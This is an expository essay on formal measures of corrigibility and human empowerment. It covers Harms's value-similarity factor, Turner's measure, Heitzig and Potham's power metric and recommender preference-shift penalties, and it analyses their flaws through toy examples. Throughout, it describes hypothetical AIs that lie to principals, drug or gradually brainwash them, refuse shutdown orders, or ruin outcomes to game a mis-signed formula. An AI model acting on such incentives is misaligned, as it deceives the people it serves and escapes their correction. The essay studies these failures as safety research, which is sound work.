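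Partial pressure is harder to assess. Harms suspects it could be proved that any pressure on the principal's action, from the AI or elsewhere in the environment, reduces the principal's power, but he doesn't offer a proof. The conjecture holds in some simple cases. For example, if the AI makes Alice order pizza at a random tenth of her meals, regardless of what she wants, her power falls by a tenth, from 42.5 to 38.25.

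But it can fail if Alice already has a bad habit. Suppose that when cake isn't her favourite, she still orders it 40% of the time out of habit, and otherwise orders her favourite. With perfect servants, her power is 30. The AI takes cake off the menu, so she orders whichever she likes more of pizza and broccoli. She is worse off if cake was her favourite, but in the other two-thirds of cases she now always gets her favourite. Overall, her power rises to 33.3. In this example, removing cake increases her power if habit makes her order it more than a third of the time when it isn't her favourite.

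Harms could reply that the habit is a kind of pressure from the environment, and the AI is only counteracting it. That reply would defend the conjecture for people whose actions come entirely from their values, but real people also act from habit. An AI that only wanted to empower them would have a reason to remove options they tend to choose by mistake, even when someone wants those options. Harms's broad definition counts this as manipulation.

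### Lies that get Alice what she wants

Alice's beliefs influence her actions, but Harms doesn't model them separately. He averages over them, so they affect her power only through what she does and what happens as a result. If a servant falsely tells her that there is no pizza, she may order cake when she wants pizza, which would reduce her power.

A lie can also lead Alice to order the right food. Suppose she makes mistakes because she distrusts the new cook and sometimes avoids his dishes. Telling her truthfully that he is well trained would halve her mistakes and give her a power of 46.25, the same score as the clearer menu. Telling her falsely that the old cook has returned would end her mistakes and give her a power of 50, the same score as the remade Alice. If the AI cares only about her power over her meals, it has a reason to lie.

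Broadening the domain to include whether Alice knows the truth about her kitchen might help, because some of the possible values in Q would then give weight to that outcome. An AI that lies to her no matter what she says takes away her power over it. But she keeps much of that power if the AI would stop lying when asked, and her power over her meals still counts. The definition penalises lies that stop Alice's actions from serving her values, but it doesn't penalise false beliefs in general.

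The problem gets worse when the AI is very capable. Harms considers a case in which Alice's action fully expresses her values and the AI then produces the best possible outcome according to those values. In this limit, the formula for power no longer depends on the environment, so what Alice knows about her kitchen or anything else doesn't affect her power, as long as she can express what she wants.

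The main objection to deception, that it stops the principal from noticing the AI's mistakes, doesn't apply here because the AI makes none. Harms says that his formula does nothing to make the agent safe when its model of the world is wrong, and has no special term for warning the principal about results she didn't foresee. Honesty doesn't follow from this formula, though it might follow from one that included the AI's mistakes and the principal's ability to catch them.

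### Power as information

Harms's objective gives an AI an incentive to remake people because it counts their mistakes. An alternative is to measure only what people could do, ignoring how well they would do it.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv used the word "empowerment" for a measure of this kind in 2005. They defined it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the states that follow. In the simplest case, it is:

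max I(a; s′)

I(a; s′) is mutual information, which measures in bits how much an observer can learn about the resulting state s′ from the action a. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions. With perfect servants, Alice can reliably produce three different meals, so her channel capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With careless servants, it is about 0.40 bits.

Alice's own mistakes don't affect her channel capacity, because it depends on what she could order and not on what she actually orders. An AI that maximised this capacity would have no incentive to make her more reliable. Persuading her to order pizza for the rest of her life wouldn't reduce it either, because she could still order something else. Her capacity would also stay at 1.58 bits if the servants secretly swapped two dishes, so that an order for cake always brought broccoli and an order for broccoli always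 brought cake. Each order would still produce a different meal, although Alice would no longer know how to get the one she wanted.

Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, applies a similar idea directly to correction. He measures the largest possible mutual information between the human's policy now and the AI's policy at a later time:

max I(πᴴ at time t; πᴬᴵ at time n)

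A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The maximum is over the policies that the human is mentally capable of following, and the calculation takes the current state and the AI's current policy as given. The measure is 0 if the human can install only one new policy, and log₂ 3 if the human can reliably install any of three. An AI scores 0 if it disables the terminal used to reprogram it or kills the human before any correction.

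Turner's measure penalises manipulation that leads every human policy to the same result. If the AI influences people so strongly that they always install the program it wants, they have no control over its later policy. The measure doesn't penalise persuasion in his example, because he assumes that people can ignore it if they try. This assumption makes sense for a single argument, but it is less reassuring for gradual influence. An engineer who has come to dislike shutting anything down may still be mentally capable of doing it, so the score can stay the same even if the engineer will never do it again.

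Turner notes that smarter people can correct an AI in more ways, so an AI might raise its score on his measure by making its principal smarter, for example by teaching them or altering their brain. The measure would also give a high score to an AI that killed its principal just before carrying out their last correction. Turner describes the measure as capturing one aspect of corrigibility and says it isn't safe for a smart AI to optimise.

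### Power to achieve many goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, return to people's goals and mistakes. Jobst Heitzig is a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham is also Harms's co-author. They imagine a robot that never tries to learn what people actually want. It considers a fixed set of possible goals and estimates how likely a person would be to achieve each one if they had it. The person's power is:

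log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability of achieving goal g, and Σ adds the terms for all possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliable outcomes. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results between them, has 0 bits.

As with Harms's fixed Q, the robot gains nothing just by replacing a person's goal with another. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes it an explicit axiom that a person's power may depend on how achievable the various goals are, but not on which goals they are. This keeps the robot from favouring people with convenient desires, but the measure also doesn't capture the loss when someone stops wanting what they used to want.

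The 2025 model includes a number for how reliably each person picks actions that serve their goals, and this number can vary with the situation. Heitzig and Potham say this gives the robot an incentive to choose situations in which people are more rational. They want the robot to improve human thinking, for instance by teaching useful skills. But with ζ = 2, their measure ranks Alice's options in the same order as Harms's. She has 1.28 bits of power if the AI does nothing, 1.44 with the clearer menu and 1.58 if the AI remakes her.

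Counting the person's mistakes also gives the robot good reasons to change its own behaviour. An AI that maximises channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, while this robot would offer only as many as the person can handle. It would also ask for confirmation before acting on an order that might be a slip. In one example from 2025, a patient person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot asks for confirmation twice. Under the formula used in that example, this raises the person's score for achieving a goal from 0.90 to about 0.99, where 1 means certain and immediate success, so the robot could then gain very little by reshaping the person.

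Confirmation works well in this example because each mistake is independent of the last. It would help Prince less on a Friday night, since he would still be drunk when Cora asked again. An agent that takes human mistakes into account has the strongest incentive to change people when the mistakes come from lasting features of the person. If it ignores mistakes, this incentive disappears, but so does its reason to care whether people can still use their options well.

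Heitzig and Potham's robot may also have a reason to deceive people. In both versions of their work, they acknowledge that it might give people false beliefs about each other if accurate beliefs would make people's goals harder to achieve. Suppose two neighbours share a well that will last through the summer only if both save water. Each would save water if they expected the other to, but neither expects it, so the well will run dry. The robot could falsely tell each neighbour that the other has promised to save water. Both would then do so and be able to achieve more of their goals.

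Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this kind of influence is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's total power by their measure. They suggest discouraging it by penalizing differences between how people expect others to behave and how the robot's model predicts those others will behave. But the lie about the well might escape this penalty, because once both neighbours believe it, each correctly expects the other to save water. The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, so the robot could still lie about how much water was left.

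## Penalising changes in the principal's values

Harms relied on the value-similarity factor to stop an AI from rewriting its principal's values for the sake of empowerment. How much protection this gives depends on how the AI calculates the factor and how much power the change would add.

### The value-similarity factor

Harms's score for a policy π is:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

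P(V | π) is the AI's estimate of how likely the principal is to have each possible set of values if the AI follows π. P(V | π₀) is the same estimate for the null policy. Both are probabilities of what the principal will actually want, unlike the fixed distribution Q in the definition of power. The function sim is 1 if the two estimates are identical and approaches 0 as they stop overlapping.

Harms left the exact form of sim open but gave an example:

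sim = exp(−D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it is:

D = Σᵥ P(v | π) · ln[P(v | π) / P(v | π₀)]

The sum covers every possible set of values v, and ln is the natural logarithm. D is 0 if the AI's policy makes no difference to the probabilities, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose that if Cora does nothing, there is a 90% chance that Prince will still want to drink on Fridays next year and a 10% chance that he won't. A policy that makes the two outcomes equally likely has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, which gives a factor of about 0.6. Secretly drugging him makes it practically certain that he won't want to drink, so the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, and the factor is 0.1.

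When an AI makes it certain that its principal will have a particular set of values, this version of the factor equals the probability that the principal would have had those values anyway. The AI estimates this probability itself, so the penalty is weaker when the AI knows less about its principal. If Cora had never seen Prince drink and thought there was a 50% chance that he didn't want to, the factor for drugging him would be 0.5.

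Harms also wrote a separate formula for manipulation:

manipulation(π) = [1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))] / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

The term max(0, −empowerment(π)) is the power that the policy takes away from the principal, or 0 if it takes none away. A policy that changes nothing scores 0. One that takes away 3 units of the principal's power without changing their values scores 3, and one that also halves the value-similarity factor scores 7. Drugging Prince scores 9 even though it makes him more powerful, because a gain in power doesn't offset a change in values in this formula.

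Harms had planned to use a measure like this in his sketch for the shutdown problem, where an AI lost 200 points for manipulating its principal. But nearly every action has some tiny chance of changing what a person wants, so the AI would have lost 200 points for almost anything it did. He therefore dropped the separate rules and scored corrigibility directly, as empowerment times similarity.

He multiplied the two quantities because adding them would have forced him to decide how much change in values 15 units of empowerment was worth, and he didn't know what units to use. He argued that both quantities have to be high to maximise their product.

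### The price of changing someone

Multiplication still requires an exchange rate, which the choice of sim sets. Harms didn't work out the rate for his example function, but it follows from the formula.

Take Alice's choice between a clearer menu, which raises her power by 3.75, and a remaking that stops her from ever misordering, which raises it by 7.5. Suppose the remaking also changes some of what she wants, for instance by removing her taste for variety. The menu leaves her values alone, so it scores 3.75. The remaking scores 7.5 × exp(−D), which is higher than 3.75 unless D is greater than ln 2, or about 0.69. If remaking her gives k times as much empowerment as the harmless alternative, it wins unless D is greater than ln k:

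| Empowerment from remaking, relative to the harmless option | Divergence at which the two tie | Chance that she would have had the new values anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.69 | 50% |
| 10 times | 2.3 | 10% |
| 100 times | 4.6 | 1% |

The last column applies when the AI makes it certain that Alice will acquire the new values. With a hundredfold gain, the AI would give Alice values that she would otherwise have had only slightly more than a 1% chance of acquiring.

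A change to the principal's values need not be dramatic to bring a hundredfold gain. Harms limits values to a fixed range, so power cannot grow without limit, but a change that adds 5 units is still a hundred times better than a harmless option that adds 0.05. The penalty also depends on the choice of sim. With exp(−D/10), which is still 1 for identical distributions and still falls towards 0 as D grows, the AI would accept ten times as much divergence for the same gain.

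The factor never makes doing nothing better than an empowering change. Harms assumes that every set of values has some probability, so the factor is always above 0, and any policy that increases the principal's power scores higher than doing nothing, which scores 0. If there is a 10% chance that Prince would have lost his taste for alcohol anyway, drugging him raises his expected power by about 3.4 units, which the factor reduces to 0.34. So by Harms's two formulas, drugging Prince is manipulative and also more corrigible than leaving him alone.

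Multiplication does protect the principal better the more the AI is already doing for them. Suppose Cora's other work adds 5 units to Prince's power. If she leaves his desires alone, she scores 5. If she also drugs him, the factor applies to everything she does for him, and her score falls to about 0.84. To gain from changing him, she would need another method that multiplied her total contribution by more than ten.

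The product also ranks policies wrongly when empowerment is negative. A policy that takes away 10 units of power scores −10 if it leaves the principal's values alone and −1 if it changes them enough to make the factor 0.1. An agent with the option of doing nothing has no reason to choose either policy, since doing nothing scores 0. But a training process that compared two such policies would favour the one that also changed the principal's values.

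### Influence that costs nothing

The factor depends only on Alice's values. Neither lying to her about who is cooking nor telling her the truth changes which foods she likes, so the factor is 1 in both cases and the AI still prefers the lie, because it is more effective. The AI could also train her to order her favourite food by reflex without penalty, provided her tastes stayed the same.

Some changes in values also go unpenalised. Suppose Cora can't tell whether Prince prefers tea or coffee and assigns each a probability of one half. A drug that reverses his preference, whichever it is, leaves both probabilities unchanged, so the factor is 1 even though his preference has certainly changed. The factor compares overall probabilities across the possible versions of Prince and doesn't measure whether each version's values stay the same.

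The factor penalises a change in Prince's values whether or not he consents to it. If Prince asks for the drug because he is tired of his hangovers, the drug changes his values as much as if Cora had given it to him secretly. Following his request may increase his power in other ways, but the factor still lowers the policy's score. Harms's stories about Cora, however, depend heavily on the difference between offering Prince a change and imposing one on him.

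### Teaching, undoing and defending

Harms called his measure of value change overly simple when he introduced it. He pointed out that it would discourage an AI from helping people develop better values, even by talking to them about the history of philosophy. If a lesson changes the principal's values only slightly, with a divergence of 0.05, the AI loses only about 5% of its score. But that 5% applies to everything it does for the principal, so a very useful AI would lose more by teaching than a less useful one.

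Harms's partial reply is that facts that change someone's plans don't change their terminal values, the things they want for their own sake. If Prince learns that his favourite bar has closed, he makes other plans for Friday, but he still wants the same kind of evening. An AI that understood this distinction could tell him about the bar, or teach him most of medicine, engineering or law, without penalty.

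Philosophy is different because it can change what people want for its own sake. A student who reads about animal minds may start to care about fish, and not just because doing so serves an older aim. If we say that the student always cared about suffering and only learned that fish can suffer, then almost any change could count as new information about an old value, including changes that a manipulator caused. Harms's reply can help only if the AI has some way to separate values from beliefs, and his formula doesn't provide one.

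The factor can also reward Cora for manipulating Prince to undo an earlier change in his values. Suppose she recommends a novel to him, and it unexpectedly turns him into a vegetarian. If her policy has an empowerment of 10 and the divergence is now 1, her score is about 3.7. She can bring it back to 10 by making him lose his new conviction, and she would gain more by doing this if he had changed more. Harms recognised that an AI might brainwash its principal in this way to undo changes it had caused.

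Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, pointed out that the factor also stops an AI from defending its principal against other manipulators. Suppose a cult is recruiting Prince and has a 90% chance of winning him over if Cora does nothing. The factor is 1 if she lets the cult proceed, but if she protects him so well that he is certain to keep his present values, it is 0.1, the same as for secretly drugging him.

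Dai thought the penalty would probably apply even if Prince had asked for protection. Harms agreed, and added that Cora couldn't even let Prince use a general tool she had made for him, such as a fortress, to keep the cult out. In the extreme case, she might manipulate him on the cult's behalf so that his values ended up as they would have been without her.

Dai also asked what would happen under the null policy. An AI that does nothing looks broken, so its owners would probably replace it, and their values would then depend on what the replacement did. Harms partly answers this by comparing the principal's values with what they would be if the AI paused only for the present moment. This would at least allow Cora to build the fortress when Prince asked for it.

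### An allowance for influence

One reader proposed an allowance in place of the comparison with inaction. Each instruction would carry an approved amount of influence, which the AI would avoid exceeding. If asked to teach Prince philosophy, the AI would estimate how much each simple way of doing so would change his values, then choose one with a typical amount of influence.

This AI wouldn't try to stop Prince from changing his mind or steer him with carefully chosen explanations. If it wasn't sure how much influence he wanted, it would ask, as it would about any other part of the task. The reader also wanted to exempt actions that straightforwardly protected the principal's safety and lines of communication, which would help with Dai's problem.

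Harms liked the idea but gave a counterexample. Suppose a propagandist gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. An AI with an allowance for a philosophy lesson could use it to promote those values and collect the resources. Prince's values would change no more than in an ordinary course, but the changes would serve the propagandist. Harms concluded that the AI would have to stay within its allowance and also use it in a way that was typical of the task.

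An allowance for changes in the principal's values needs to specify what may cause them. A good teacher and a paid propagandist might both make a student care less about money. The teacher gives arguments that the student can examine and reject, and would accept it if the student came to care more about money instead. A measure of how far the student's values moved can't distinguish these cases. Basing the allowance on how much typical teaching changes values helps, but only while most teaching is honest. If AI tutors commonly slipped in a little persuasion for a sponsor, the allowance would include its effect.

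### Natural shifts in recommender systems

Researchers had tried to penalise changes in people's preferences before Harms wrote his formula. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommender systems that learn to maximise engagement over a long period. These systems have an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. Standard measures of engagement wouldn't reveal this, because a user with completely new preferences can be just as engaged as before.

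Their approach was to define some "safe shifts" in preferences and penalise departures from them. One candidate was for users to keep their initial preferences, but people's tastes change even without a recommender, so they also used "natural preference shifts". Ideally, these would be the changes a user would go through if they could access and take in all the available content. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they used the changes that would happen if the recommender showed items at random. A random recommender still influences people, but it isn't designed to steer them.

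The 2022 system applies its penalty by scoring the items the user picks against the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with a random recommender. It adds the three scores, weighting them equally in the experiments. The weights make the trade-off explicit, whereas in Harms's formula it is implicit in sim.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. The users all started in roughly the same place, and they chose more predictably in some parts of the circle than in others, which gave a recommender a reason to move them there. The table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated users, for recommenders that trained directly on these users:

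| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural-shift preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender did best by the preferences that users ended up with and worst by the other two standards. With the penalty, it lost about 30% of its score on those preferences but did far better by the other standards. Its total score was higher, as expected, because it was trained on that total. More interestingly, the method still worked when the recommender trained on a model of the users, which had learned only from what past users had seen and chosen. That recommender scored 15.52 on the simulated users themselves, compared with 3.36 without the penalty.

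These results are only a demonstration, because the experimenters set up the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change people, and real preferences are more complicated than points on a circle. They also had to assume they knew how users' preferences led to choices. A longer list of safe shifts would make the penalty less strict, but they acknowledged no list was likely to be complete, so the method would still penalise some harmless influence.

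Two years later, a group that included three of the same researchers criticised this kind of baseline in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). They noted that an AI which judges results by people's natural preferences gives up on helping them improve beyond those preferences, and can still have a reason to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet but has never tried, and would hate it if he became one. Without the AI he would keep his ambition, so an AI that judges by his natural preferences encourages him to become a poet, and he ends up miserable.

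Harms's factor would count this change against the AI, because it compares Derek's old and new values directly instead of using his old values to judge his new life. Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter version of this approach in 2024. Under their rule, the AI must leave the course of a person's preferences exactly as it would have been without the AI. Within that limit, it satisfies whatever preferences the person has at each moment. This prevents the AI from influencing preferences, but in most of their examples the only policy the rule recommends is to do nothing. Harms's factor is less strict because it penalises such influence without forbidding it.

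They also proposed letting the AI act only if every possible version of the person would like the result at least as much as inaction. An AI could then teach someone to read if neither the illiterate nor the literate version of them objected. But if it could turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the version of Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories would object, and the AI would have to do nothing. They compared eight objectives and found that each either could lead to unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

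Like Harms, they rely on comparing the AI's behaviour with inaction, and they acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. Showing items at random is an obvious substitute for inaction in a recommender, but there is no equally obvious one for an AI that runs a household, answers questions and defends its owner from intruders.

### The minus sign

Harms discarded the whole formula in 2025 because of an error in the definition of power. That definition takes the result when Alice's order comes from her own values, v, and subtracts the result when it comes from other values, v′. In both cases, her face shows v′ and the definition scores the result by her own values.

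Suppose the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome. Alice's face and her order always agree in the second case, because both come from v′, but they usually disagree in the first. The AI can therefore recognise the second case and make its result as bad as possible, which raises the AI's score because the formula subtracts that result.

Harms considered this possibility and thought it was harmless. In the second case the AI sees only v′, so it can't tailor a disaster to v. But it can produce an outcome terrible by nearly any standard. When v and v′ are the same, the disaster appears in both terms of the subtraction and cancels out, so it doesn't lower the AI's score.

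A case with two possible sets of values is enough to show the problem. Suppose the two are equally likely, and each has an outcome that is worth 1 to people with those values and 0 to everyone else. Ruin is worth −1 to everyone. An obedient AI brings about the outcome that Alice orders. A ruinous AI does the same when her face and her order disagree, but ruins everything when they agree:

| | Obedient AI | Ruinous AI |
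|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| v and v′ differ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Average power | 0.5 | 1 |

The ruinous AI scores twice as much. In real life, Alice's orders usually come from her own values, and her face shows the same values, so the AI ruins everything almost every time she asks for something and behaves well only in a rare case. The AI also scores higher when the ruin is worse. If ruin is worth −10 to everyone, it scores 5.5.

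Harms concluded that an AI with this objective would have a reason to make itself incorrigible and convert as much of the universe as it could into garbage, or into whatever people with typical values would find most horrifying. The value-similarity factor wouldn't prevent this, because the AI could do it all without changing what its principal wants, so the factor would stay at 1.

None of the researchers who read the formula had noticed the error, though Harms says few people examined the mathematics closely and nobody else at MIRI checked it seriously. He found it only when he worked through a toy problem at a reader's request. He now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents human values.

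### Attempts to repair the measure

The obvious repair is to remove the subtracted term and score the AI only on how well Alice does when her order comes from her own values. In the two-value case, the obedient AI then scores 1 and the ruinous AI scores 0. But Harms subtracted that term so that someone whose actions make no difference would count as having no power.

Without it, an AI can score well by pleasing most people regardless of what they ask for. Suppose Alice mumbles so badly that her order reveals nothing. Under the original formula, every response scores 0, because the result doesn't depend on her values. Under the repaired one, guessing scores 0.5, while collecting resources worth 0.8 under either set of values scores 0.8. Harms feared that an AI might gather power this way whenever its instructions were unclear. The AI would still have a reason to help Alice speak more clearly,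 since a clear order would let it score 1.

His second repair keeps the subtraction but adds a third set of values, v\*. In the subtracted case, Alice's order comes from v′ while her face shows v\*, so her face and order agree no more often than in the other case, and the AI can no longer tell the two apart. The obedient AI scores 0.5 and the ruinous AI scores 0.25.

This repair still gives the AI a reason to make outcomes worse for people with other values. In 2024 Harms had already noticed, with some worry, that an AI could increase power under his definition by making the world that suits one set of values terrible according to the others. Suppose a spiteful AI gives Alice what she orders and adds something that she doesn't mind but people with the other values hate, so that the outcome is worth −1 to them. The scores in the two-value case are then:

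| | Original formula | No subtraction | Third set of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruinous AI | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Spiteful AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the second repair, spite scores twice as much as ordinary obedience. Alice gets what she asked for, but the AI also makes the world one she would hate if she later changed her mind. Removing the subtraction takes away the reward for spite but gives the AI no reason to avoid spite.

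A reader suggested subtracting only half of the second term as a compromise, expecting this to prevent ruin but not the accumulation of resources. It prevents ruin when there are two possible sets of values, where obedience scores 0.75 and ruin scores 0.5, but not when there are ten equally likely sets, where obedience scores 0.95 and ruin scores 1.3. Values match by chance much less often with ten sets than with two, so the ruinous AI's disasters seldom reduce the first term.

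Harms adopted neither of his repairs. The first seemed likely to encourage power-seeking, and the second made the formula more complicated without capturing what he meant by power. He recommends keeping the formalism only as a cautionary tale. He had warned from the start against putting his measure at the centre of a training process. He still thinks corrigibility is the right target.

### Protecting values after the repairs

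Even a sound measure of power would have to deal with changes in values separately. If Alice's servants respond only to her orders, the subtracted term averages 0, so removing it changes nothing. The clearer menu still adds 3.75 units of power and remaking her still adds 7.5. The second repair gives the same figures. Both repairs keep the fixed distribution Q, so neither depends on what Alice actually wants, and an AI using either could replace her values whenever this made her more effective.

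Measuring success by the principal's actual wishes would bring back an older problem. Harms, who posts online as Raelifin, warns that an agent trained to get its principal what they want might manipulate them into wanting things that are easy to provide, such as paperclips. A designer could add a requirement that the agent help in a natural way, without changing what the principal wants. Harms expects anyone who works out what this requirement means to arrive at either corrigibility or something much more complicated.

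Harms would rather teach an AI from examples than from a formula, because he trusts people to spot subtle incorrigibility in a concrete situation more than he trusts an equation that training can only approximate. Dai asked how anyone would choose the examples without knowing what it means to leave someone's values alone. If the examples mixed several ideas of manipulation, chance would determine which one the AI learned.

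Harms accepted that the collection would have to start as a mixture. He would begin with a narrow set of familiar tasks, try to list every form manipulation could take in them, and use only conservative examples that nobody disputes. Outside those tasks, he would train the AI to be passive, then relax this gradually as experiments showed what it had learned. For an AI that only books meetings, the list might be fairly short, with items like hiding a free slot or inventing a deadline. An AI that teaches philosophy would need a much longer list, and people would disagree about what belonged on it.

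## Which version of the principal the agent should serve

A measure of the principal's power has to specify which version of the principal it covers. Real principals change their minds, and an AI that works for someone for years will influence how. The Prince who wants a drink tonight, the Prince who will wake up with a hangover, and the sober Prince whom Cora could create by secretly drugging him might all want different things from her. The instruction to empower Prince doesn't specify which one she should serve, and the sober Prince will exist only if she gives him the drug.

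Harms acknowledged this problem in a reply to a reader. He said empowerment looks like a natural opposite of manipulation, but this is probably incomplete, because some of the people an agent might empower exist only as a result of what it does. The reader had imagined a series of images that changes the preferences of anyone who sees it. One agent might regard the viewer as a damaged version of its principal, while another might see the same principal with new and legitimate wishes. The two would behave identically until they were clever enough to find such images, so testing them earlier wouldn't reveal the difference.

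### Averaging over time

Harms first extended his formula by scoring each moment separately and taking the average. The principal has a separate set of values and a separate action at each time step, but the domain covers the whole of history, since people care about the past and the future as well as the present. The score is:

averageCorrigibility(π) = (1/T) · Σₜ empowermentₜ(π) × sim(P(Vₜ | π), P(Vₜ | π₀))

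T is the number of time steps, Vₜ is the principal's values at step t, and sim is the value-similarity factor from the single-step formula. Every version of the principal counts equally, and Harms found three ways this goes wrong.

An old command can bind the agent forever. If Prince once ordered Cora to turn everything into paperclips, obeying him empowers the Prince who gave the order, and the term for his empowerment stays in the score permanently. Later orders to stop add their own terms but can't cancel that one. Harms wasn't sure whether this was entirely bad, because it would also stop a future Prince with a brain tumour from undoing an order to make the world better.

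Cora may also refuse an order to shut down, because every later Prince would lose a useful servant. Suppose obeying today gives today's Prince 50 units of power but takes 1 unit from the Prince of each of the next 364 days. Cora then scores higher by staying on. Similarly, she may refuse to spend money because a later Prince might want it. Telling her that the later Princes would also want her to shut down doesn't help, because the formula counts everything they might want, regardless of how likely they are to want it.

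The third failure Harms describes comes from the AI that would replace Cora if she did nothing. If the replacement would have gradually changed Prince's values, the formula rewards Cora for changing them in the same way. If she expects any AI in her position to reason like this, she has more grounds to think the replacement would have brainwashed him too.

The arithmetic produces a fourth failure. As in the single-step formula, a low similarity factor shrinks a loss of power. But in a sum over time, gains at one step can pay for losses at another, so the agent may have a reason to cause a loss. Suppose Cora can add 20 units to Monday's power by spending savings that Tuesday's Prince needs, which costs him 10 units:

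| What Cora does | Monday | Tuesday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spends the savings | 20 | −10 | 5 |
| Spends the savings and changes Tuesday's values (factor 0.1) | 20 | −10 × 0.1 = −1 | 9.5 |

Brainwashing Tuesday's Prince nearly doubles her score, even if his new values make him no happier about the missing money. The factor meant to protect his values rewards her for changing them on the day she has harmed him. Multiplying the factor by power instead of by the change in power would remove this reward wherever power is positive.

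### Why the latest command should win

People normally expect a new order to replace an old one. Harms listed the reason for this as an open question, and *why should corrigible agents favor the present*, an essay he reviewed in draft, examines it through a simple case. On Monday the principal tells an agent to buy apples every week, and on Tuesday to buy oranges instead. The agent should buy oranges, but the obvious explanations are incomplete. Tuesday's principal usually knows more, but people also forget things, and they can still give orders when they do. If knowing more conferred authority, the agent could also refuse today's order because next year's principal will know better.

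The agent can't serve only the principal of this instant either, because every command takes time to reach it. By the time the agent acts, the command comes from a past version of the principal. The agent could assume that the principal still agrees with the command, but it would then be guessing what they want instead of listening to them.

The essay argues that the principal must keep the ability to correct the agent, so later commands take priority over earlier ones. A short delay is harmless, because even an ordinary agent takes a moment to hear and understand an order. But an agent that gives every command equal weight is too hard to correct. If the principal has ordered apples on 364 days and then orders oranges once, they must order oranges another 364 times before the agent switches. Harms's average over time has much the same fault.

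This explains why Tuesday's order should override Monday's, but it doesn't address how Tuesday's principal came to hold their opinion. An agent that spends Monday night making the principal love apples will never face a contradictory order on Tuesday, even if it would have been willing to obey one.

### Weighting the present

Harms's alternative to the average gives most of the weight to the present. To say what "the present" means for a machine, he starts from the fact that it has no built-in knowledge of the time and must work it out from clocks, memories and whatever else it observes. If it can't distinguish Monday from Tuesday, it has to follow the same policy on both. He then weights each time step by the agent's own probability that this step is now. He describes the idea in words, but it amounts to:

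presentCorrigibility(π) = Σₜ p(t) × empowermentₜ(π) × simₜ(π)

Here p(t) is the probability that the current step is t, and simₜ is the similarity factor for that step. Suppose that on Tuesday, sticking to Monday's order is worth 100 units to Monday's Prince, while switching to a new order is worth 10 to Tuesday's Prince. With equal weights, Cora sticks to the old order. If she assigns 99% probability to Tuesday and 1% to Monday, the old order is worth 1 and the new one 9.9, so she switches. She also obeys a shutdown order, because the later Princes who might miss her have almost no weight.

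Future versions of the principal have almost no protection. If Cora could make Prince sharper tonight with a stimulant that would leave him useless tomorrow, the formula would give almost no weight to tomorrow's Prince. Harms suggests spreading the weight slightly to times around the present, perhaps with a separate penalty for manipulating past and future principals. He hopes this might make the agent check with its principal and keep its actions local, but he calls both hopes wishful thinking. Spreading the weight without such a penalty would also restore some of the reward for brainwashing a principal the agent has harmed.

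### Pausing for one moment

In Harms's other baseline, the AI pauses only for the present moment. He imagines an AI that consults a quantum coin every minute. The coin has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of making the AI freeze for that minute, and otherwise the AI acts normally. The baseline is what the principal's values would be if the AI happened to freeze now. Nobody would replace an AI because of a one-minute pause, so the imaginary replacement doesn't affect the calculation, and the baseline is close to the principal's current values.

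With this baseline, Cora can defend Prince against the cult that is trying to recruit him, even though her protection may make a large difference to what he believes over a year. If he asks her for a fortress and she stops building for one minute, his values at the end of that minute will be almost the same as if she had continued, so the factor stays near 1 throughout.

The short comparison that permits a slow defence also permits slow manipulation. Suppose that Cora's ordinary work adds 5 units to Prince's power, and that he would gain another 3.75 if he stopped wanting to drink. She thinks there is a 10% chance that he has stopped wanting to drink. If she raises that chance to 90% in one step, his expected power rises by 3 units, but with Harms's example function the factor falls to about 0.17. Her score would drop from 5 to about 1.4, so she does not make the change.

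Now suppose she does it with remarks over dinner, raising the chance by one percentage point a day for 80 days. Compared with a one-day pause, each day's remarks add 0.0375 units and reduce the factor only to about 0.9995. She scores about 5.03 a day instead of 5, so she makes the remarks, and Prince ends up changed by the same amount. This happens because KL divergence shrinks with the square of a small change, so the penalty for each of the 80 steps is far less than an eightieth of the penalty for making the whole change at once.

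A longer pause would catch more of this campaign. But if the imaginary pause lasts long enough, the cult reaches Prince while Cora is frozen, and she again loses points for protecting him. The designer needs a pause long enough to catch slow persuasion but short enough not to penalise slow defence. There may be no such length, since both can take a year.

### An agent that rewrites itself for today

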